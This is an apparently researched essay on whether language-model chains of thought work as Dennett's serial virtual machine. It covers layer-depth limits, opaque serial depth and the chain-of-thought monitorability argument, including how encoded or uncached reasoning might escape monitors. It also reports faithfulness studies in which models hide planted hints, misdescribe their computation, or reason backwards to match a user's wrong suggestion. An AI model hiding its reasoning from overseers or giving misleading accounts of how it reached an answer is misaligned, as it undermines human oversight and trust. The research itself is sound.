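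Any actual model is also finite. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, argue that a trained model of fixed size is equivalent to a machine with a finite, though enormous, number of states. No single model can therefore imitate every Turing machine. The theorems showing that transformers can do so apply to idealised models whose text and precision may grow without limit. The limit on a single pass likewise applies as inputs grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out a model that handles every list of up to 600 swaps. Finding out how long a chain a particular model can manage requires looking at its layers.

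### Eighty layers or eighty thousand

A model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 sequential layer steps in one forward pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens and each depends on the one before, it can carry out about $80 \times 1{,}000 = 80{,}000$ sequential steps.

In an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache can't replace useful writing for long, even though it can hold results that never appeared in the text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 meaningless words while tracking the cups internally, one swap per layer, and has reached the thirtieth swap at layer 30. When it processes the next token, it can fetch that result at layer 31 and continue. But the first pass could also have continued at layer 31, and both run out of layers at 80. The cache passes results only to higher layers, so a chain of unwritten results can be at most 80 layers long, however many tokens the model writes. To extend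 the chain, the model has to write a token that depends on the result and start again from the bottom layer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI safety on this fact. If sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text, people can watch that text for signs of bad intentions. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they read, since a model could in principle write its intermediate results in a code.

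Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument more precise. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations it can carry out between one readable point and the next. They count operations rather than layers because one network's layer may do much more than another's. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding up 8,192 numbers counts as 13 steps: a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. They calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, because a more efficient circuit might do the same work in fewer steps.

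Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

For 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this is $80\times(52+17+17)=6{,}880$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80. A chain of thought has the same opaque depth as one forward pass over its full text, because the count restarts at every written token. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model whose chain of thought has an opaque depth above 17,000, and opaque depth has grown slowly in recent years. The large increase in serial computation since 2024 has come mostly from models writing more tokens.

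All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model originally learned to use them by imitating human text, even if later training has made its chain of thought hard to follow. The choice can matter a lot, as it does for DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that it is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if people can read them.

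### When the cache could break the limit

The limit assumes that each layer runs once, from bottom to top. *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Fortune, September 2026) relayed The Information's claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, running some layers several times for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that this repetition need not pass anything extra from one token to the next. If it doesn't, the depth would be greater but still limited.

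That depends on how the model uses its cache. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, MBaert (2026) describes a model that runs its layers ten times per token but has only five places to store the results, so the sixth round overwrites what the first stored. When the model processes the next token, its first round can read the sixth round's results, even if the model has written nothing useful. The unwritten chain could then grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works.

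MBaert also tested whether models could follow long lists of operations without writing any steps. Astra managed lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. He then found that Astra could sometimes guess the results statistically, so he made new versions, including one that consisted only of swaps. Every model scored lower on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. If a model has to follow the operations one by one, a doubling of depth is hard to reconcile with so large a lead. But a network can combine swaps in pairs, so a good score on them may come from better use of parallel computation rather than a longer chain of sequential steps.

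### How much fits in a token

Writing gives an ordinary transformer a way back to the bottom of the stack, but a narrow one. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, put it, only the sampled token returns, and the model discards the vector from the top layer. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most

$$\log_2 200{,}000\approx 17.6\text{ bits}$$

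A vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers can hold $8{,}192\times16=131{,}072$ bits, about 7,400 times as many as one token can. A sequence of 1,000 tokens can hold less than a seventh of that.

Both figures are maximums. A network probably can't make good use of every bit in a vector, and most tokens are far from random. After "The ball is at", there are only five sensible continuations, which can carry at most 2.3 bits, but the next step needs no more than that. The arrangement of all five cups takes only 6.9 bits, because there are 120 possibilities. A chess position needs more than one token, and a half-finished proof may need hundreds, so the model has to write down the parts that later steps will use.

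The limit of 17.6 bits applies only to information passed from the last layer back to the first. The model also caches a key and a value for each token at every layer. If these are as long as the main vector, an 80-layer model stores 160 vectors per token, or about 21 million bits, though many models use shorter keys and values to save memory. The cache can therefore hold far more information than the text. But if the model forms a plan at layer 60 without writing it out, later passes can use it only in their last 20 layers, from layer 61 upwards.

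## When a chain of thought would count as a serial virtual machine

When a model tracks a ball by writing "The ball is at 4" and then "The ball is at 5", it looks like a small serial program running on a parallel network. The complexity results show that written steps can help a model compute an answer, but not that they do so in a particular case. The model might already have the answer, like a schoolchild who finds it at the back of the book and then writes out the steps of the sum.

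For the purposes of Dennett's hypothesis, a chain of thought would count as a serial virtual machine if it met four conditions:

- *Storage:* the text holds the results that later steps need.
- *Reading:* each step depends on the content of what the model has already written.
- *Programming:* given different text, the same network carries out different procedures.
- *Prediction:* if someone changes a written step, what follows changes as the rules of the procedure predict.

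This list is an interpretation of Dennett, who never drew up such a list himself. He died in April 2024, a few months before OpenAI introduced o1, so he never assessed a reasoning model.

### Why each condition is needed

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she forgets everything she has done since she came in. In each interval she can read the board, think, and add one word. She can still solve a long problem if she writes down what she will need next. Levy and colleagues conclude that only the text carries information from one forward pass to the next, because the model could recompute the key-value cache from it.

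In that sense, though, even a row of dots carries the state, since the question and the dots together determine every activation. The storage condition should therefore require the result itself to be in the text, so that a later pass can read it instead of working it out again from the question. "The ball is at 5" meets this condition, but a dot doesn't. The text is also the only record of random choices. If a model could begin with either of two methods, the sampled token determines which one it uses. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) relies on this in its proofs, where the chain keeps track of the current branch of a computation.

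Storage isn't enough without reading. A clerk with a superb memory might write down every intermediate result and never look at the paper again.

The other two conditions are easier to see in a program that Levy and colleagues use as an example. It computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from all those before it:

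$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

At every step the program reads the numbers so far, computes the next one and adds it to the list. If someone changes the 14 to a 15, the program writes 44 instead of 42, as the formula predicts. But the program can't do anything else. Dennett's machine is valuable because the same brain can do long division and later rehearse an apology, and the programming condition requires that flexibility.

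Suppose the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program still works just as well. If someone changes the 24 to a 25, the program writes 54 instead of 52, but a reader who applied the formula to the numbers as written would expect 1,024. So a text can drive a serial process without meaning what it appears to mean, and only the prediction condition would reveal this. Dennett's hypothesis needs the rules to be roughly those of ordinary language, because the woman looking for flints answers the question she hears.

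### A clerk, a press secretary, a log file and a baker

A clerk who does long division on paper meets all four conditions. To divide 952 by 7, she takes one 7 out of the 9 and writes the remainder, 2. She brings down the 5 to make 25, takes out three 7s and writes the remainder, 4. Then she brings down the 2 to make 42, takes out six 7s and has her answer, 136. If she goes to lunch after the second step, a colleague can finish the sum from her sheet. If someone changes the remainder of 4 to a 3, she will divide 32 by 7 and end with 134, remainder 4. If she is given instructions for adding up wages, she can follow those instead.

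Her sheet doesn't show how she knew that 7 goes into 25 three times. A chain of thought can likewise leave out everything that happens within a forward pass and still meet the conditions.

Suppose a minister has cancelled a bridge to save money, and her press secretary writes that the ground was unsafe. If he tears up the statement, the bridge is still cancelled. The statement meets none of the conditions as an account of how she reached her decision. It would fail even if he had truthfully written that the bridge cost too much, because the statement would still have had no effect on her decision.

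However, his sentences do depend on one another. Once he has written "unsafe ground", he will mention engineers and avoid mentioning the budget. An experimenter who changed one phrase and looked only at the next sentence might conclude that the reasoning happened in the text. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to check whether changing the phrase also changes the decision.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares the chains of thought of strong models to a press release of this kind. She also describes patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right half, a patient would get up and walk. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the word, but the patient confidently explained that he wanted to get a drink.

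A log file can be accurate and still meet none of the conditions. A backup program may record that it copied 312 files at 9.14, but it never reads the line again, and deleting the file makes no difference to the backup. Levy and colleagues likewise distinguish a log, which records what has happened, from a state, which contains what the process needs to continue. A file can change from a log to a state. After a power cut, for example, many databases read their own log to work out which changes to restore.

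People who talk while they work are a mixed case. Suppose a baker is counting cups of flour aloud, and at "six" a colleague shouts "nine". If she continues with "ten", she was using the spoken count to keep her place, so at that moment she met the conditions of storage, reading and prediction. She also meets the programming condition if she can talk herself through different recipes. But her complaints about the oven don't help her make the bread, and most of the information she needs is in her memory or on the table.

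A long chain of thought may well be like the baker's talk, in which only some lines affect the result. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) changed a carried 2 to a 4 in a model's working for 8,493 × 7. The model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the school method would with a carry of 4. But in another problem, where the model was multiplying by 1, it seems to have copied the number and ignored the altered carry.

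### Dennett's five claims applied to a language model

Applying Dennett's claims to language models is also an interpretation, and most of the claims have to change to fit. Parallelism applies most easily, since a forward pass does most of its arithmetic at once. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and likens Dennett's multiple drafts to an auction of ideas inside the transformer. The resemblance is loose, because circuits in a brain run at their own pace, while each layer of a transformer can start only after the layer below it has finished.

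Language models produce one token after another because engineers wrote a loop that makes them do so, whereas in Dennett's story people had to pick up the habit of serial thought. The order of the tokens is weak evidence about how the model reasons. A model that lists the capitals of Europe has to write them in some order, but any order would do. A chain of thought is serial in a more interesting sense if later steps need the results of earlier ones.

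The claim about language is in one way stronger for an ordinary transformer than for people. A person can feed a result back into her thinking as an image, but a transformer can send a result from its top layer back to the bottom only as a token. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls the monologues of reasoning models reminiscent of the introspection that people report. Anyone with access can read, copy or edit a model's monologue, which makes it much easier to test than inner speech. But the tokens may not carry their usual meanings, as the altered Catalan numbers show.

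Culture shapes a language model from the start of training, through the text it learns from. Dennett's machine is a late addition to a brain that evolved for throwing things and picking berries, and that a baby uses for months before learning a word. A language model's weights are random before training, and whatever specialists it has form as it learns to predict text, so there is no older machine for culture to reorganise.

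The consciousness claim doesn't follow from the other four, for people or for models. The clerk's procedure for long division meets all four conditions for a serial virtual machine, but nobody would attribute experience to it. In the theory that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) defend, for example, a conscious machine would have to make selected information available for flexible use and monitor itself.

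### What is virtual about a hard-wired loop?

One could object that a language model's chain of thought is not a virtual serial machine, because engineers built the sequence in when they wrote the token loop. Dennett's idea is interesting because a brain with no built-in sequence comes to behave as if it had one.

This is right about the built-in loop, but the loop is the same whether the model divides 952 by 7, follows a ball or translates a letter. The model learned the procedures for these tasks in training or gets them from the prompt, and nobody built them in. A laptop's processor also has a built-in cycle for carrying out instructions, but the word processor it runs is still software. So a language model could run serial virtual machines even though its seriality isn't virtual.

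The comparison is imperfect because seriality is built into language models, whereas Dennett said that the seriality of the human stream is not hard-wired. But if the bottleneck in human decisions turns out to be built in, people are like language models in this respect.

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) defines a virtual machine more strictly, as instructions and data stored at addresses in a digital memory separate from the processor. It argues that brains have none of the features this requires. If that is right, Dennett's machine isn't a virtual machine in people either.

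A language model comes somewhat closer. Its prompt can hold both instructions and data, every token has a position, and the model can use attention to retrieve relevant information. ACM Queue's *Virtual Machinations* describes a form of virtual memory in which a program loads relevant passages from a database into the model's text and removes others, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. But the ability to follow the instructions is spread through the model's weights rather than stored at an address. Dennett needs only the looser sense, in which a virtual machine has its own states and rules.

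### Buckner's inner speech and other comparisons

Several authors have come close to this comparison, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have called a chain of thought a "Joycean machine" in print, although a passing use would be easy to miss. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* uses the name when discussing Dennett, but not for language models. It adds that the machine needs the right sort of low-level noise to produce useful variations. Random sampling gives a language model some noise, which may or may not be the right sort.

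Buckner doesn't think a language model on its own is a good candidate for a mind. He calls these models "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of a vast number of people with different views. They lack lasting goals, an imagination, and memories that carry over from one conversation to the next. He proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, in which other networks handle perception, memory and action.

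One of his examples is Google's Inner Monologue robot. One module describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model plans what to do next. All three add text to the same prompt. When asked to put coloured blocks into bowls that don't match, the planner writes out a goal for each block and then chooses an action. In one test, researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted to the system that this was why it had failed, and it proposed finding a lighter block.

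This robot is closer to the story of the flints than a reasoning model is, because the module that describes the scene has information the planner lacks and passes it on in words. Inside a transformer, attention already carries information between parts, and words are useful mainly for returning finished results to the bottom layer.

Buckner traces his proposal to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who argued in 1988 that a parallel network could run a slow, serial "conscious rule-interpreter" as a virtual machine, with sentences as its program. Buckner thinks this is now within reach. Companies already put the programming condition into practice when they steer their models with a system prompt, a set of plain English instructions that users don't normally see. But Buckner is mainly interested in what a whole language model could do for other networks, while the four conditions concern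 what the written text does for the model that wrote it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Antikythera book, compares chain of thought to what psychologists call System 2, which is slow and deliberate, whereas System 1 is quick and automatic. On tasks designed to expose hasty mistakes, chatbots tend to make the same ones as people when they answer without a chain of thought, and they avoid many of them when they use one. Since the same network answers both ways, he suggests that people may also have only one system, which can answer at once or take several steps. He also suggests that the sense of being one self to whom things happen in sequence may come from having a single text to which everything is added in order.

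That is close to Dennett's view, but Agüera y Arcas doesn't think slow thinking began with people. He supposes that *Portia* spiders, which solve difficult problems patiently in many small steps, use something like long chains of thought. If they do, a serial stream needs neither words nor culture. Foundation for American Innovation's *Thinking out loud or talking in your head* suggests nearly the opposite, that System 2 may have been internalised language all along. That is hard to reconcile with the men with severe aphasia who could still do arithmetic.

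The philosopher Keith Frankish has a theory of System 2 that resembles Dennett's more closely. As Anna Strasser presents it, System 2 is a virtual mind, formed by culturally transmitted habits that reorganise the activity of an older mind. She adds that this makes building an artificial System 2 somewhat more tractable. But in *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Frankish uses a different idea of Dennett's, the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He asks how far this helps to predict a chatbot's replies, and concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states. One can answer his question without knowing whether the chatbot's written steps affect its replies.

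Šekrst starts from Dennett's view that the self is a story the brain tells, often after the fact. She doesn't claim that language models are conscious. But she argues that if such a view is right, a chain of thought that gives a false account of the network's workings resembles human self-narration, and training it to give a true one would remove the resemblance. The Joycean machine leads to a different test, which is whether the answer depended on the chain of thought. A story made up afterwards would fail this test, though it might still qualify as self-narration. A working machine also doesn't have to describe its own hardware. The clerk gets 136 even though her sheet contains nothing about her neurons.

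## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Two common complaints about a chain of thought are that the model would have given the same answer without it and that it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. Researchers have called a chain "unfaithful" for either fault, but a chain can have one without the other.

Written reasoning can accurately describe how a model reaches an answer and still be unnecessary for reaching it. In work that Šekrst describes, Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The network activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin", although the text never mentioned Texas. If the model had first written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, this would have been a fair account of how it gets the answer, but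 it gets the answer without writing those steps.

A chain can be misleading and still produce the answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model writes four sentences arguing for C, never mentions the professor, and answers C. If someone deletes the four sentences and the model now answers B, then the argument produced the answer, even though it left out why the model argued for C. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that hints can change the answer through a chain that doesn't mention them.

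In this report, "faithfulness" means only that a chain of thought correctly states what led to the answer. The comparison with Dennett's machine depends more on whether the written reasoning affects the answer, which many of the best-known experiments don't test.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' chains of thought leave out something that influenced their answers. They added a cue to the prompt that had no bearing on the right answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it.

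Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models.

Young first put 498 multiple-choice questions to each model without a hint. He then asked them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third said somebody had got it by breaking into the answer key. There were six kinds in all, making 35,856 runs with a hint. In 10,276 of these, the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young checked only those chains for an acknowledgement. (He asked each question only once without a hint,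 so a few of the switches may have been chance.)

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

These numbers depend a good deal on how the chains are scored. Young also scored them by searching for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and passing the unclear cases to three other models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Sonnet had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer, while a phrase search counts any mention. So the models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but only about half of their chains treated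 her opinion as a reason. The wording of the hint probably matters too. Young's hints were more explicit than those Chen and colleagues used, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in theirs.

In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The comparison to the minister's press secretary therefore fits the final reply better than the chain of thought.

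Training models to reason appears to make their written reasoning more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models did. But they can be oddly selective about what they mention. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

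Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A chain of thought turns a computation spread over a whole network into a sequence of sentences, so it will always leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains judged unfaithful were faithful by other tests, and with more compute, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. They are right that an incomplete account needn't be false. But if the professor's opinion changed a model's answer from B, an account that doesn't mention the opinion omits the main reason for the answer.

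### The same question both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault without using hints, which are artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which one question reverses the other, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

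One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and also answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and to the second, where the correct answer is yes, 126 times out of 200.

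A single inconsistency could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on one question had to be at least 50 percentage points higher than on its reverse. Its answers across all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

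Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often start with a bias towards one answer and then find reasons for that answer. They could partly detect the bias in the activations before the model had written any reasoning. They admit another possibility, that changing the wording changes which facts the model recalls.

Either way, the text may still have produced the answer. Models often gave the same film different release dates in their answers to the two questions. If a model writes 1994 for one film and 1997 for the other, and then concludes that the second came out later, the conclusion follows from those dates, and the bias would have worked by changing them.

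### Cutting and altering the text

Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer requires changing the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected 100 chains of reasoning per question, typically about four sentences long. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and made the model answer immediately. In a second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

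| Questions | Correct without a chain | Correct with one | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are roughly averages over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the chains. The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for the algebra problems and hardly at all for the school science questions. The logic problems show that a chain can affect the answers without improving them.

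One of the algebra problems says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose the correct option, 7.2%. When the 24% in its chain was replaced with 20%, the model continued correctly from the mistake and got 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The altered number clearly affected the answer, much as a wrong remainder would mislead a clerk doing long division.

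An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the text, or it may have used it and corrected the mistake, as a clerk might correct a wrong remainder on her sheet and still reach the original answer. So high rates in the table are stronger evidence that the answer depends on the text than low rates are that it doesn't.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the wording. This is some evidence that the chains helped through their ordinary meaning, although the test covered only a 2023 model writing short chains.

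*Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Suppose a model decides whether to approve a loan by first filling in a checklist, and the rule is to approve if every box has a tick. If it ticks every box and approves, its decision agrees with the checklist, but it might have reached the decision directly from the application. The test is to change the checklist and see whether the decision changes as the rule requires:

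$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{number of cases where }d=R(c)\text{ and }d'=R(c')}{\text{number of cases}}$$

Here $c$ is the checklist the model wrote, $c'$ is the altered one, and $R$ maps a checklist to the decision the rule derives from it. The model's decisions before and after the change are $d$ and $d'$. A case counts only if both decisions follow the rule. This is nearly the same as a numerical version of the prediction condition for a serial virtual machine.

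### Which sentences matter

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and much of what they write could be padding. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual sentences in chains from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They collected one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten competition problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

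For each sentence, they went back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence there and everything after it. They set aside the continuations whose new sentence meant much the same as the old one. Then they compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A\mid S)\,\big]$$

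$S$ is the original sentence, $T$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without $S$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. The replacements are sentences the model might well have written itself, so this method avoids the odd text that planted mistakes can create.

The most important sentences tended to be plans and changes of mind, rather than calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, for example, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first favoured 20. Its chances of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, where it planned to convert the number to decimal. It worked out that the number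 is 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and later explained that the first 6 needs only three binary digits because the leading zero in 0110 doesn't count.

If Bogdan and colleagues had stopped the model at sentence 13 and asked for an answer, they would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. When they used this method across their chains, calculations looked most important. Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short, so they may have underrated plans for the same reason.

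Plans and calculations seem to play different roles. Once the reasoning includes a plan to convert to decimal, the number 419,430 is almost certain to follow. Replacing the sentence that contains the number makes little difference, because the model will compute it again. The plan resembles an instruction and the number resembles data, and a serial virtual machine needs both. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured how much the later sentences changed. Blocking the sentence with the plan to recheck the answer of 20 affected the sentence that noted the discrepancy and the one that explained it, so later steps were drawing on earlier ones.

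This is the best evidence here for the reading and programming conditions, but it comes from 20 chains by one fairly small model. The problems were also difficult for the model, so it probably couldn't have answered them without writing. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything the model wrote after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and that text made almost no difference to the answer.

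### Looking inside the network

A model may still be able to use a fact after the step containing it is deleted from the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model instead of the text. They took a sentence from the model's chain of thought, trained the model until that sentence became less likely, and asked the question again without letting the model write a chain. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on what the sentence described.

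They tried this on four models with between about 3 and 8 billion parameters. Removing at least one step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. The training left about 95% to 99% of the answers to unrelated questions from the same sets unchanged. But people's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the step's effect on the model's answer.

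This test measures faithfulness, not whether the text affects the answer, because the model answers without seeing the text. Tutek and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain. A high score can mean that the chain was true but unnecessary, as with Dallas and Austin.

Mediation analysis is meant to measure how much the written reasoning affects the answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) separates the direct effect of a question on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. If the answer depends little on the chain of thought, the direct effect is large and the indirect effect is small.

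Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, look for the indirect effect inside the network. They run a model on a question with reasoning and again without it. Then they repeat the run with reasoning, but at one layer they overwrite the activations at the positions of the reasoning with activations from the other run. They record how much less likely the right answer becomes, as a drop in the logarithm of its probability. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the text. Apart from some safeguards against very small numbers, their index for layer $\ell$ is

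$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell})}{\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell}$ is the drop from overwriting the reasoning and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell}$ the drop from the control. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model trained to reason, and 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often answer without using their written reasoning, and that training a model to reason matters more than its size.

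The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. The reasoning came from the datasets, so the experiment tested whether models use reasoning they are given, not whether they use their own. A low index at a late layer may also mean that attention had already copied the relevant information from the reasoning to other positions, as the researchers point out. In another test, on questions that invite common misconceptions, the index was close to zero, but the "reasoning" there was only the instruction to think step by step, which contained nothing the models could use to answer the questions.

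### How Claude added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own work comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced which internal features contributed to its answer, 95.

Researchers found that a language model added two numbers using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model needed both paths to get the exact answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

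When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 95. The network had actually computed the answer differently. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from the many texts in which people do so, and had separately learned to add by getting sums right.

The example shows that Claude's explanation was wrong, but not that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer. Claude gave this explanation after answering, when it could no longer affect the result. If Claude had first written out the school method ("6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1"), it could have read the 1 from the text and used it to add the tens, as a model did when researchers changed a carried digit in its multiplication. Claude would then have carried the one, although the network might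 still have used its two paths to find 6 + 9. The school method can therefore be a true description of the longer computation that runs through the text, even if it is a false description of a single forward pass.

In a more troubling case from the same paper, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, adding that he had got 4 by hand. Claude couldn't compute the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4. The trace of its activations showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The answer shaped the reasoning, as the decision to cancel the bridge shaped the press secretary's statement.

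### Why difficulty matters

Lanham and colleagues' results suggest when written reasoning is likely to produce a model's answer and when it is likely to be for show. They gave models of several sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and compared the answers with and without written steps. For a given model, the steps changed the answer more often when the sum was longer, and for a given sum, they changed it less often in larger models. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

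A model's answer can change when it doesn't write out its reasoning, even if the written steps weren't useful. A model that can't do a sum either way, for example, will probably give two different wrong answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the limit on a single forward pass, since a larger model can find more answers without the text.

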